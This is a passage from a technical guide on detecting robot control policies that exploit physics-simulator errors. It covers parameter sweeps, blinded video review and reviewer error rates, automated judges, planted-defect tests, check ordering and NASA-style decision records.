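Perturbation searches in simulation can predict real failures much better than real successes. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports tests of 120 perturbed cases both in simulation and on LeoRover, a small wheeled robot. Of the 61 cases that failed in simulation, 58 also failed on the robot, but so did 28 of the 59 that passed in simulation. The proportions may be quite different for walking or grasping than for navigation, but these results are a good reason to treat a failed perturbation test as stronger evidence than a pass.

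The auditor can't estimate a failure rate from the failures a search finds, because the search selects for failures. That estimate still requires random trials. A search can also miss a failure region with a sudden edge, because the score doesn't change until the policy is tested inside the region.

Very large perturbations are useful for measuring robustness but poor for finding exploits. Among other changes, *RoboAda* (2026) tests manipulation policies with objects that look the same but are 100 and 200 times heavier than normal. Many policies that don't exploit the simulator would fail to lift a cup that weighed as much as a person, so failing this test isn't a sign of an exploit.

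### Exploits that pass the sweep

The sweep can't show whether a policy depends on an effect that the simulator has no parameter for. If every simulated link is rigid, changing its mass and length will never make it bend. The sweep will also miss battery sag, gear backlash and heating if the simulator doesn't model them. Some of the joint models in the previous section lacked static friction, and an auditor who varied only viscous damping would not have discovered the omission.

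Exploits that work at every setting also pass this test. If the 5-hertz spring from the account of Sims's swimmers carried a 10% heavier mass, its energy would still grow about 35-fold in a second, instead of fiftyfold. The response curve would slope gently, with no peak at the training value, but a finer timestep would immediately reveal the error. Even large changes don't always remove a contact fault. When Zhou and colleagues replayed failed bowl-stacking episodes with the object's mass raised to 100 grams, its median peak speed was still 2.1 metres per second.

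Finally, varying one parameter at a time misses errors that matter only together. Suppose a joint has a stiffness gain of 60 newton metres per radian and a damping gain of 1.5 newton metre seconds per radian, as in the simulated model of Spot. For slow movements, a delay of $\Delta$ seconds leaves an effective damping of roughly

$$k_d - k_p\,\Delta.$$

A delay of 15 milliseconds lowers the joint's effective damping from 1.5 to 0.6, and halving the damping gain lowers it to 0.75. The joint stays damped with either error alone, but both together lower the effective damping to −0.15. Unless friction in the joint makes up the difference, oscillations then grow until the robot shakes or falls.

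Drawing the parameters independently would eventually find this combination, but it can misrepresent how likely the combination is, because real errors often occur together. A battery mounted on the robot's back adds mass and moves the centre of mass backward, and cold grease can increase friction in every joint. Muratore and colleagues note that fitting a simulator to measurements can also give the covariance of the fitted parameters, which describes how their errors vary together. If the auditor draws parameter sets using that covariance, the sampled robots will resemble ones that could exist.

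## Reviewing rollout videos

Every check so far measures something an engineer thought of beforehand, but training can produce a strategy that nobody expected. Watching the robot is often the quickest way to notice one. The humanoid that propelled itself on its hips would have looked fine in a table of speeds, but two seconds of video would have shown that it wasn't walking.

Most developers already watch videos of their policies, though often only a few favourite clips. A review counts as evidence only if the auditor chooses the clips by a rule and measures how often the reviewers are wrong.

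### Choosing the clips

The auditor draws clips from three groups:

- Random episodes, which show how often the policy does something strange.
- The best-scoring episodes, where an exploit that raises the score is most likely to appear.
- Episodes that another check flagged, which show whether its alarms are right.

The results for each group of clips have to stay separate, because even if half of the flagged clips look wrong, that doesn't mean the policy exploits the simulator's physics in half of all rollouts.

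Before the review, the auditor removes file names, scores and success messages, adds clips of a control policy filmed from the same cameras, and shuffles everything. A reviewer who knows that a clip set off an alarm will look harder for a fault in it. Several reviewers then watch each clip separately and note the time of anything on a written list:

| Sign | Simulator error it may reveal | Innocent cause to rule out |
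|---|---|---|
| Feet slide while carrying weight | Wrong friction | A slippery floor |
| A foot or object vibrates | Repeated overlap and separation | Joint gains set too high |
| A body suddenly speeds up | Violent removal of an overlap | A hard but real impact |
| An object moves before anything touches it | False contact, or force at a distance | Contact hidden behind the gripper |
| A limb passes through a body | Missed collision | A visible shape larger than the collision shape |
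| An object hovers, or follows an open gripper | False support or sticking | A thin support that the camera can't see |

Hovering is worth looking for in rollout videos. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 500 video-game clips with physics faults into 17 categories. Gravity faults made up 40% of the clips, and most of these showed objects that hung in the air or rose by themselves.

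The form should also ask the reviewer to describe in one sentence how the robot does the task. A list covers only the signs its writer expected, but a description such as "it hooks its foot under the table and pulls" gives the auditor a strategy to investigate.

### Measuring the reviewers' errors

The auditor includes some clips already known to be good or bad, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Good clips can come from a policy that already works on the real robot. Bad clips can come from episodes with a confirmed simulator error, or from an engine in which the auditor has planted one. Some of the planted errors should be small, because reviewers tested only on obvious errors will seem better at spotting them than they are.

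Suppose the reviewers catch 70% of the known bad clips and then find nothing wrong in 59 random clips. With perfect reviewers, the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty episodes would be about 5%. Since these reviewers miss 30% of the faults, the bound rises to $0.05/0.7$, or about 7%.

False alarms matter even more when exploits are rare. If 2% of episodes contain a visible exploit, and reviewers catch 80% of those but also flag 10% of normal episodes, then only

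$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 14\%$$

of the flagged clips contain one.

Raw agreement between reviewers can look better than it is. Two people who each mark a random 10% of clips as faulty will agree on 82% of them, because both usually answer "normal". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If these reviewers agreed on 90% of clips, kappa would be only 0.44. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

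Higher kappa values are possible with clear definitions. In *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently labelled 761 computer-generated robot videos for five kinds of physical violation. They agreed on 86 to 95% of the videos, depending on the kind of violation, and kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.86. They discussed their disagreements only afterwards, which is the right order because earlier discussion would have hidden how often they differed. More reviewers help with borderline clips, and Zhou and colleagues used five for the flying can. But reviewers can all miss the same fault, so the known clips are still needed even when agreement is high.

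### What happens between frames

A video at 30 frames per second shows one instant every 33.3 milliseconds, or about one in every eight physics steps if each step lasts 4 milliseconds. If an overlap exists for only one step, the chance that a frame shows it is $4/33.3$, or 12%. A can that leaves its basket at 22 metres per second may travel 73 centimetres before the next frame. The reviewer sees the can at rest in one frame and in the air in the next, and cannot tell whether the robot, the basket or the physics engine launched it.

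Fast vibration can also look slow on video. At 30 frames per second, a foot that bounces 125 times a second, the fastest a 4-millisecond simulation step allows, seems to bounce only five times a second. A foot that bounces exactly 30 times a second seems to stand still.

To see what happened between the frames of a finished video, the auditor has to render a new frame for every physics step from the saved states, because slowing the video down can't show moments that were never rendered. Played at 30 frames per second, the new video runs 8.3 times slower than real time, so a ten-second rollout takes 83 seconds to watch. This is worth doing only around suspicious moments.

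Reviewers should still watch at normal speed first, because slow motion makes weight hard to judge. When a video is slowed by a factor of 8.3, a dropped object appears to accelerate at about 1/69 of its normal rate, and it is hard to tell whether a robot is floating slightly.

### Other views, collision shapes and forces

A single camera often can't show whether two things touch. Yang and colleagues point out that a gripper in front of an object overlaps it in the image even when there is a gap between them. People can also misjudge the direction in which a ball moves on a screen. Duinkharjav, Kang and colleagues show in *Evaluating Visual Perception of Object Motion in Dynamic Environments* that a different camera angle can reduce this error. Two views at right angles and a close-up of the contact are a reasonable minimum, and a simulator can render all three from the same saved rollout.

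After reviewers record their first judgment, the auditor can show them the same clip with the collision shapes displayed. Reviewers can then spot shapes that don't match the rendered bodies, such as one that fills a mug's opening.

Arrows for the contact forces show what the engine computed, even if it is wrong, so an arrow between a can and a basket wall that don't touch is good evidence of a false contact. Each frame should show the largest force since the previous frame. Otherwise, a contact that lasts one simulation step will usually fall between frames and leave no arrow.

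### What people miss in animated physics

The most detailed evidence about human viewers comes from computer animation. In *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*, O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues (2003) showed people a grey ball that rolled in from the right and struck a stationary ball at an angle. The researchers changed what happened after the collision, and viewers pressed one button if the event looked natural and another if it looked distorted. Each group had 14 or 15 people.

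After each answer, the program made the error larger if the viewer had missed it and smaller if the viewer had noticed it. It stopped after eight reversals in direction. The average error size at the last four reversals gave the threshold at which the viewer accepted the event half the time.

Several of the results matter for a review of contacts:

- Viewers accepted a delay of 60 milliseconds on average between the impact and the struck ball's movement. That is 15 physics steps of 4 milliseconds.
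- They accepted extra speed after the collision more readily than lost speed, and the same was true of spin.
- When the camera angle hid the gap, they accepted a ball that moved before anything touched it far more readily.
- They were much less sensitive to errors in the path of the striking ball than in the path of the struck one, perhaps because they were watching the struck ball.

The preference for extra speed is a problem for an auditor because many exploits give the robot free energy. But the preference doesn't hold for every kind of movement. Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to recorded human jumps and found that viewers noticed added acceleration more easily than added deceleration, and errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed. If the second result carries over to robots, an exploit that gives a hopper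 extra height is harder to spot than one that gives it extra forward speed.

The bias can reverse direction within one experiment. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations* (2014), viewers were less tolerant of a ball that left a virtual person's hand too slowly than of one that left too fast. When a mechanical ramp launched the ball instead, they became less tolerant of too much speed.

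The body's appearance also matters. In *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008) found that people were more sensitive to some errors when a more human-like character made the movement. Reviewers might therefore notice more errors on a humanoid than on a robot arm, though nobody in these experiments judged a robot.

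Studies of animated balls and characters are only indirect evidence for robot review, and copying a threshold from them would be a mistake because thresholds vary a lot even between similar experiments. O'Sullivan and colleagues' viewers accepted angular errors almost twice as large as those in a 1987 experiment with flat discs, possibly because the balls were three-dimensional. Real reviews are probably harder in one respect, since these viewers judged a single collision on an empty background and knew that some of the collisions were wrong. O'Sullivan and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people missed more bad collisions when they were looking elsewhere or when similar objects filled the scene.

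### Physics faults in video games

Game developers have the same problem, because many physics faults don't crash the program or leave an error message. Of the 32 software practitioners Li and colleagues asked, 84% relied on visual inspection at least sometimes, and 88% said physics faults were hard to notice with the naked eye. They rated inspection 3.1 out of 5 for effectiveness. Most had two years' experience or less and few knew physics engines well, so this is weak evidence about expert reviewers.

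Li and colleagues also tested automatic methods on 1,000 game clips, half with a physics fault and half without. The best method for deciding whether a clip contained a fault asked Gemini, a general model that accepts video and text, to rate how natural the motion looked on a five-level scale. It was right 69.2% of the time, catching 62% of the faulty clips and, by the paper's figures, wrongly flagging about 24% of the normal ones. A simpler prompt that asked whether the video followed the laws of physics was right only 56.8% of the time.

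Current models may do better, since the study dates from 2025. But its faulty clips came mostly from YouTube and Reddit, where people post the most obvious glitches. A simulator error that gives a robot slightly more grip would be much harder to spot.

### Automated judges for robot videos

Two papers from November 2026 test automated judges on robot videos. Both judge videos from world models, which are neural networks that generate footage of what they predict will happen. Neither tests rollouts from a physics engine, and the faults differ:

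| Violation | RoboProbe category | WorldPhy category | Can a rigid-body engine cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object moves without a plausible contact | Contact fidelity | Contact and interaction causality | Yes |
| Object appears, duplicates or vanishes | Object persistence | Entity and identity consistency | Rarely, though a fast ejection can look like vanishing |
| Body passes through a solid | Solidity | Impenetrability | Yes |
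| Robot link or rigid object changes shape | Robot deformation, object deformation | Geometric and material plausibility | No |
| Parts separate or joints move wrongly | – | Connection and joint constraints | Yes, if the solver fails |
| Object hovers, falls at the wrong speed or accelerates for no reason | – | Support and motion dynamics | Yes |

Robot deformation was the most common violation in Yang and colleagues' videos, and a simulator with rigid links can't produce it. Their average results are therefore of little relevance to physics exploits, but their results for contact and solidity are more relevant.

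RoboProbe combines geometric measurement with vision-language models, which read images and answer questions about them in text. To judge solidity, it works like this:

1. One program outlines the moving object and the stationary one in the video.
2. Another estimates their shapes in three dimensions.
3. The system looks for frames in which the object may have gone through a surface without clearing its edge.
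4. Gemini looks at those frames, together with earlier safe ones, and estimates the probability of penetration.

A separate model checks the evidence, for example whether the system outlined the right object, and can order a new measurement.

Yang and colleagues measured agreement with human labels as the probability that a video with a violation scores higher than one without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RoboProbe averaged 0.894 over its five categories. Gemini 4 Argon, given 16 evenly spaced frames and no measurements, averaged 0.828. For solidity, replacing the evenly spaced frames with ones chosen by geometry raised Gemini's score from 0.781 to 0.894.

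That gain is the most useful result for a simulator audit. Sixteen frames from a ten-second rollout are more than 150 physics steps apart, so a brief contact will almost certainly fall between them. The simulator's log already contains the exact poses and contacts, so an auditor can use it to choose better frames without estimating geometry from pixels.

RoboProbe also raises a lot of false alarms. Each of its five measures flagged 8 to 18% of 130 videos of real robots, which can't have broken the laws of physics. Yang and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds on the same set of videos, so the rate on new videos could be higher. Its agreement with people was lower on a separate benchmark with its own labels, between 0.76 and 0.79 for the three categories tested.

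In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to do the full review, using more than 12,000 yes-or-no human ratings. Each rating covered either one of the six physical categories or whether the robot followed its instruction. The model gives a reason before each answer. On 1,400 ratings kept out of training, it agreed with people 73.7% of the time, compared with 71.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general model tested.

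The trained judge was worse at rating the faults most like physics exploits. It agreed with people on 69.5% of ratings for contact causality and 65.8% for support and motion, slightly below Gemini 3.8 Flash on both. It was better at comparing whole videos, picking the one people preferred in 39 of 50 pairs, and in 38 of 50 with video generators it had not seen in training.

An automated judge of this quality could help choose clips from thousands of rollouts, but it shouldn't decide whether a policy passes. The auditor should run it on the known good and bad clips first, since its error rate on engine rollouts is unknown.

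### Faults that look normal

Even a good reviewer can't see some exploits on video. A movement that needs an impossibly strong motor looks the same as one that doesn't, and reviewers can only tell them apart by checking the torque log.

Small energy gains are hard to see in a rollout video. If a 10-kilogram hopper gains 1 joule at each bounce, it rises about 1 centimetre higher each time, which is 2.4 pixels in a video 480 pixels tall that shows 2 metres of the scene. Reviewers may notice the added height after ten bounces, but not if the policy uses the extra energy to move the hopper's legs.

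An incorrect friction coefficient often produces movement that looks ordinary. A box sliding at 1 metre per second stops after 8.5 centimetres if the coefficient is 0.6 and after 12.7 centimetres if it is 0.4. Either looks natural to someone who doesn't know the materials. Friction is even harder to judge when a foot grips without slipping, because the video doesn't show how close the foot is to slipping.

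Sliding feet are easier to check in the log than by eye. *Perceptual thresholds for foot slipping in animated characters* starts from the premise that some slip is too small for viewers to notice. Such slip is acceptable in a game, but an audit needs to detect it. An auditor can use the log to list every moment when a foot carries weight and moves along the floor, then send the largest slips to the reviewers.

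### Strange movement that works on hardware

Reviewers may reject good policies because they look odd. Typical rewards don't require a robot to move like an animal or a person, and a stiff, stamping gait may be entirely possible on the real machine. Even people who look for physics faults can be too quick to report one. Li and colleagues count a kayak that moves forward while a person runs inside it as a violation of Newton's laws. Steady motion would be wrong, but a real boat can creep forward when someone moves around inside it, because water resists fast and slow movements differently.

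The review form should therefore have one question about whether the movement is unusual and another about whether anything in it seems physically impossible. A limp belongs under the first, and a foot that pushes against empty air belongs under the second. The known good clips should include some ugly gaits that work on hardware, so that the auditor can see whether reviewers mistake unusual movement for impossible movement.

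Even a "yes" to the second question is only a reason to investigate. The auditor can look up the contacts and forces at the time the reviewer noted, then correct the suspected error and rerun the policy, as with any other alarm.

Training the policy to look more natural is not a substitute for reviewing rollout videos. A reward for smooth, familiar movement could remove a visible twitch but leave the unrealistic grip that makes the gait possible. Later reviewers would then have less to notice, and the robot would still slip on a real floor.

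## Which check catches which class of exploit

The tables below rate how well each check catches each class of exploit: "usually", "sometimes" or "misses". An E means a published experiment supports the rating, and an R means the rating is inferred from how the check works.

| Exploit class | Motor limits | Contact log | Energy account | Finer step, stricter solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from integration or solver error | Misses (R): free energy lightens the motors' load | Sometimes (R): only if the error occurs at a contact | Usually (E): bodies gain energy with no source | Usually (E): the gain shrinks with the error |
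| Collision and overlap errors | Misses (R): the motors behave normally | Sometimes (E): depth alone found about a third of RoboLab's artifacts | Sometimes (R): finds ejections, but not bodies that slip through walls | Sometimes (E): finds skipped collisions, but can speed up a false ejection |
| Wrong contact-force laws | Misses (R): false grip lightens the motors' load | Sometimes (R): finds friction above the measured limit | Sometimes (R): finds contacts that add energy, but not false grip | Sometimes (E): removes some forces at a distance, but not false friction |
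| Actuators too strong or fast | Usually (E): the torque exceeds the motor's curve | Misses (R): the contacts can be ordinary | Misses (R): motor work counts as a proper source | Misses (R): the motor is just as strong at any step |
| Effects that every simulator omits | Sometimes (R): shows heating and battery load, but not bending | Sometimes (R): gives the load for a separate bending calculation | Misses (R): a link that can't bend stores no energy | Misses (R): the equations still lack the effect |

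| Exploit class | Replay with one setting changed | Second engine | Parameter sweep | Video review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from integration or solver error | Sometimes (R): needs a flagged moment and the right setting | Usually (R): another engine rarely has the same numerical error | Sometimes (R): misses a gain that works at every setting | Sometimes (R): shows only large gains |
| Collision and overlap errors | Usually (E): slower separation rescued 18 of 21 can failures | Usually (E): PhysX threw the can from 91% of poses, MuJoCo from 5% | Sometimes (E): a can ten times heavier still flew out of 90% of poses | Sometimes (E): engineers recognised violent ejections |
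| Wrong contact-force laws | Sometimes (R): needs a setting that controls the faulty law | Sometimes (E): contact models differ on slippery ground, but agree where feet stick | Sometimes (R): finds a need for one exact friction value | Sometimes (E): shows objects stuck to a gripper, but not extra grip |
| Actuators too strong or fast | Misses (R): solver settings don't affect the motors | Misses (E): the best walker in Webots fell on the robot | Sometimes (R): only if torque, voltage or delay varies | Misses (R): the movement looks the same |
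| Effects that every simulator omits | Misses (R): no setting controls the effect | Misses (R): the second engine omits it too | Misses (E): randomised policies stopped walking once their joints had springs | Misses (R): a perfectly stiff gait looks normal |

Only 14 of the 40 ratings are based on an experiment, and most of those experiments tested an engine or a benchmark, not a policy that had learned an exploit. The rating for motor limits has the best support, because Shin and colleagues tested, both in simulation and on a real robot, a policy that had learned to rely on impossible torque.

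The ratings also assume sensible settings. Zhou and colleagues found that Bullet pushed the can out of a 20-millimetre overlap at 1.02 metres per second with its default settings, and at 10.22 metres per second with its error correction raised to 0.8. At the higher setting, Bullet might reproduce the exploit the auditor wanted to detect.

### Three policies

Three made-up policies show how the checks work together:

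- The hopper is a 10-kilogram robot trained with a 4-millisecond physics step. Its foot sinks into the floor before the engine detects the contact, and the engine pushes it out hard enough to add height.
- The runner has joint motors with a stall torque of 40 newton metres and a no-load speed of 30 radians per second. Its simulator wrongly allows 40 newton metres at every speed.
- The beam walker places its feet as little as 4 millimetres from the edge of a narrow beam. This works in simulation because its shins never bend.

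| Check | Hopper | Runner | Beam walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor limits | Normal | Alarm: 30 N m at 25 rad/s, where 6.7 is available | Normal |
| Contact log | Alarm: the foot sinks 10 mm, against a limit of 6 | Normal | Normal: up to 240 N sideways on a foot |
| Energy account | Alarm: 5.9 J unexplained per hop | Normal | Normal |
| Finer step | Alarm: hops of 30, 24 and 21 cm at 4, 2 and 1 ms | Normal | Normal |
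| Replay with one setting changed | Alarm: slower separation lowers the rebound | Nothing to replay | Nothing to replay |
| Second engine | Alarm: hops of 19 cm | Normal: the port copied the torque cap | Normal: the links are rigid there too |
| Parameter sweep | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Video review | Normal | Normal | Reviewers note the small margin |

The timestep and energy checks both detect the hopper's exploit and give the same estimate of its effect. Extrapolating the hop heights from three timesteps to a timestep of zero gives 18 centimetres. In the energy account, landings and joint friction remove 14.7 joules per hop, while the motors supply only 8.8. If the energy lost per hop is proportional to height, the motors alone could sustain $30 \times 8.8/14.7 \approx 18$ centimetres. The auditor then confirms the exploit by correcting the collision detection, keeping the 4-millisecond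 step and measuring a hop height of 18 centimetres.

Only the motor check catches the runner's exploit. With the correct torque-speed limit, the runner falls at 4 metres per second instead of reaching 6. The auditor concludes that the policy exploits simulated motors that are physically impossible, and that nothing is wrong with the physics engine.

The beam walker passes every automatic check, and the contact log only provides a number to investigate. An engineer clamps a real shin at the knee, pushes sideways at the foot and measures a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre. The simulated load of 240 newtons would move the real foot 6 millimetres, more than the 4-millimetre margin. The joint sensors can't measure this movement because the bend is below the knee. The parameter sweep missed the movement because it varied the shin's dimensions by only 1 millimetre, the measurement uncertainty.

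The auditor can now add a hinge with that stiffness to the simulated shin and rerun the policy. If its success rate drops from 97% to 35%, the policy depended on rigid links. Without the bench test, the auditor could conclude only that the checks found no exploit and that nobody had tested the rigid-link assumption.

### Planting a known defect

It would be more useful to know what percentage of exploits each check catches. Engineers can measure this by planting a defect in a simulator:

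1. Copy the engine and add one defect to the copy, such as a contact that returns 5% more energy than it received.
2. Train about 40 policies in the defective copy, with different rewards and random seeds, so that some use the defect and others don't.
3. Run every policy in the clean copy to find out which ones depend on the defect.
4. Give the policies to auditors who don't know the answer.
5. For each check, count the exploits it catches and the honest policies it flags.

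To label a policy $\pi$, the engineers compare its average return $J$ in the two copies:

$$G(\pi) = J_{\text{defective}}(\pi) - J_{\text{clean}}(\pi).$$

Aljalbout and colleagues use the term "performance gap" for the size of the corresponding difference between simulation and a real robot, whose place the clean copy takes in this test. A fragile policy can also have a large $G$, so the engineers need a third copy with a harmless change of similar size, such as slightly softer contacts. They count a policy as an exploit only if it loses much more performance in the clean copy than in the third.

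The honest policies from the defective copy are important controls. If a check flags them too, it is detecting the defect rather than a policy's dependence on it. That result can help someone repair the simulator, but it is little help in deciding which policy to reject.

Small tests can show that a check is useless, but they leave too much uncertainty to rank two good ones. A check that catches 17 of 20 exploits has a catch rate of 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 97%. If it also flags 2 of 20 honest policies, the interval for its false-alarm rate is 1% to 32%.

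The engineers should also keep the results for each policy, because totals don't show whether different checks miss the same exploits. Two checks that each catch 80% of the exploits could together catch anywhere from 80% to 100%. Repeating the test with smaller defects would show the smallest each check can detect.

Some published work covers parts of this test. Zhou and colleagues ran RoboTwin's scripted demonstration in PhysX with and without the faulty collision threshold. Repairing the threshold cut the number of episodes with an artifact from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on a bowl-stacking task. Their detector therefore responds to this defect, but they didn't train policies to exploit it. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults in small simulators and also didn't train policies to exploit them.

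### Finding real defects to plant

Real bugs are probably better test material than invented ones, which may be too easy to find. One way to find real bugs is fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) applied fuzzing to four physics engines that also compute gradients, which describe how a small change at the start of a simulation affects its result.

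One test uses the fact that, without friction or chaos, only one starting state can lead to a given final state under fixed forces. It runs a simulation, shifts the starting state slightly, and uses the engine's gradients to adjust the shifted state until a second run ends in the same state as the first. If the final states match but the starting states still differ, the simulated motion is wrong. If the adjustment never converges, the gradients are wrong.

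Xiao and colleagues generated 10,000 inputs for each of eight setups in Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble. Of these, 5,932, or about 7%, triggered an error. They treated 341 of the 5,932 as possible false positives because the results matched none of their error patterns. Many inputs also triggered the same bug. When the paper was written, the researchers and the engines' developers had traced seven bugs and fixed two.

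A robot policy could plausibly exploit some of these bugs. When several objects collided at once in Nimble, the solver applied each impulse twice and doubled the total momentum. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each timestep, so it could miss a contact in between. Other errors affected only the gradients, so they could mislead training but couldn't give a finished policy extra energy.

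The method can't test friction, which many walking and grasping exploits would involve. It is also unreliable for contacts that absorb energy. A lump of clay dropped from two different heights ends up in the same resting state, so the test would report an error even though the physics is correct.

Xiao and colleagues chose not to look for bugs by comparing physics engines, because two correct engines can disagree. This is less of a problem for a policy audit, because the policy it uses as a control shows how much disagreement is normal.

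### Running the cheapest checks first

A sensible order starts with the checks that need no new rollouts:

1. Compare the logged torques with the motor limits, and read the contact data.
2. Compute the energy account from the same log.
3. Rerun the policy with a finer timestep and stricter solver settings.
4. Run it in a second engine.
5. Sweep the physical parameters.
6. Have experts review flagged and random episodes.

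Replay with one setting changed has no fixed place, because the auditor runs it whenever another check flags a contact.

This order saves work because a policy that fails early goes back for retraining before anyone spends time on the later checks. Suppose reading the log takes 1 hour and stops 30% of policies, while building and running a second-engine test takes 40 hours and stops 60%. Starting with the log takes $1 + 0.7 \times 40 = 29$ hours per policy on average. Starting with the second engine takes $40 + 0.4 \times 1 = 40.4$ hours.

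The order can vary. A team that has never ported its robot to another engine could run the parameter sweep first, since that mostly takes computer time. Experts come last because their time is expensive and the earlier checks help choose which clips they review. A few videos are still worth watching informally at the start, in case the robot is doing something obviously absurd.

### Fixed thresholds and fresh tests

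The auditor should write down every threshold before seeing the new policy's results. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept a 10-millimetre overlap because a favoured policy has one. Each threshold can be based on a control policy, for example by using the level that the control exceeds in 1% of episodes.

False alarms make it especially tempting to change the thresholds later. If eight independent checks each flag 5% of honest policies, the chance that an honest policy sets off at least one is

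$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%.$$

Lowering the combined false-alarm rate to 5% would require a rate of about 0.64% for each check, and checks that strict would miss more exploits. It is better to accept some false alarms and decide beforehand how to respond to each alarm. Torque beyond the motor's limit might require an enforced rerun, while an odd-looking step might need only a second reviewer.

If the auditor finds an exploit, the developers repair the simulator and retrain the policy. The new policy then has to go through every check again, because it may exploit another error. For example, after the developers repair the floor contact, the hopper might learn to bounce off the springs at the ends of its joints. The old exploit may have hidden this one by earning more reward.

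The control policy also needs retesting, and both policies should start from new states because the old ones helped guide the repair. A physics engine whose results guided the repair also no longer counts as held out.

### The record for a trial decision

Someone now has to decide whether the robot may run the policy. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) is a good guide to what that person needs, although developers outside NASA don't have to follow it. Its 43 requirements cover what to do and report when a simulation supports an important decision, but they don't prescribe particular methods or a minimum level of credibility.

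Adapted to the beam walker before the bench test, the record might contain these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Crossing a beam at up to 0.5 m/s; the decision is whether to allow a first trial |
| Acceptance criteria | Each threshold, the date it was set and the result |
| Assumptions and consequences | Rigid shins; if a foot moves over 4 mm, it may miss the beam |
| Limits of validation | Measurements cover friction and motors, but not bending |
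| Defects and warnings | The solver reached its iteration limit in 3 of 500 episodes |
| Uncertainty | 97% success, ±1.5 points from sampling; error from bending unknown |
| Sensitivity | Measured for 8 of 20 parameters |
| Risk | A fall from the beam; acceptable only if the first trial uses a line on the floor |
| Dissent | One reviewer considers the foot margin too small |

The record should also include the software versions, settings and random seeds so that others can repeat the tests. NASA requires a clear statement if uncertainty has not been estimated. Results from outside the validated range must carry a warning explaining which limit the simulation exceeded, by how much, and what the consequences might be. Recording dissent is recommended, not required, but it takes almost no effort.

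NASA's example scale rates a simulation's influence on a decision at one of five levels. The influence is "controlling", the highest level, when there is no test data from the robot or a similar system and no other simulation. Credible results from another simulation lower it by one level, as does ample test data from a similar system. Having both lowers it to the middle level. A control policy with a long record on the same robot could reasonably count as a similar system.

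NASA rates validation separately, on a scale from 0 to 4. A simulation can't get above level 1 unless its results match measurements well, or match a more detailed simulation that itself meets the higher level, so agreement between PhysX and MuJoCo isn't enough on its own. NASA also advises against combining scores for different factors. The same applies to the checks, so a clean video review shouldn't cancel out a motor that exceeds its limit.

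NASA (2026) has also revised the accompanying handbook, which now includes guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

### What the first trial must still test

The first trial has to test the effects missing from the simulation, including bending, backlash, heating and the real floor. It can do this in stages:

1. Hang the robot with its feet off the ground and run the joint movements. This can reveal swapped joints, wrong signs and unexpected delays.
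2. Put the robot on the floor at low speed with a slack safety line. A tight line would carry some of its weight and could hide weak motors or poor balance.
3. Raise the speed in small steps, comparing torque, foot position and contact timing with the simulation.
4. Repeat the movement with a low battery, and continue long enough for the motors to heat up.

The team should write down the predicted ranges and stopping rules before each stage. A successful slow run gives little evidence about a fast one, as KAIST Hound's fall on the treadmill showed.

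The team can test the beam walker on an outline of the beam painted on the floor, so that a misplaced foot doesn't cause a fall. They can measure how far the shin bends with motion-capture markers on the knee and foot, and stop the test if the bending reaches 2 millimetres, which is half of the foot's margin.
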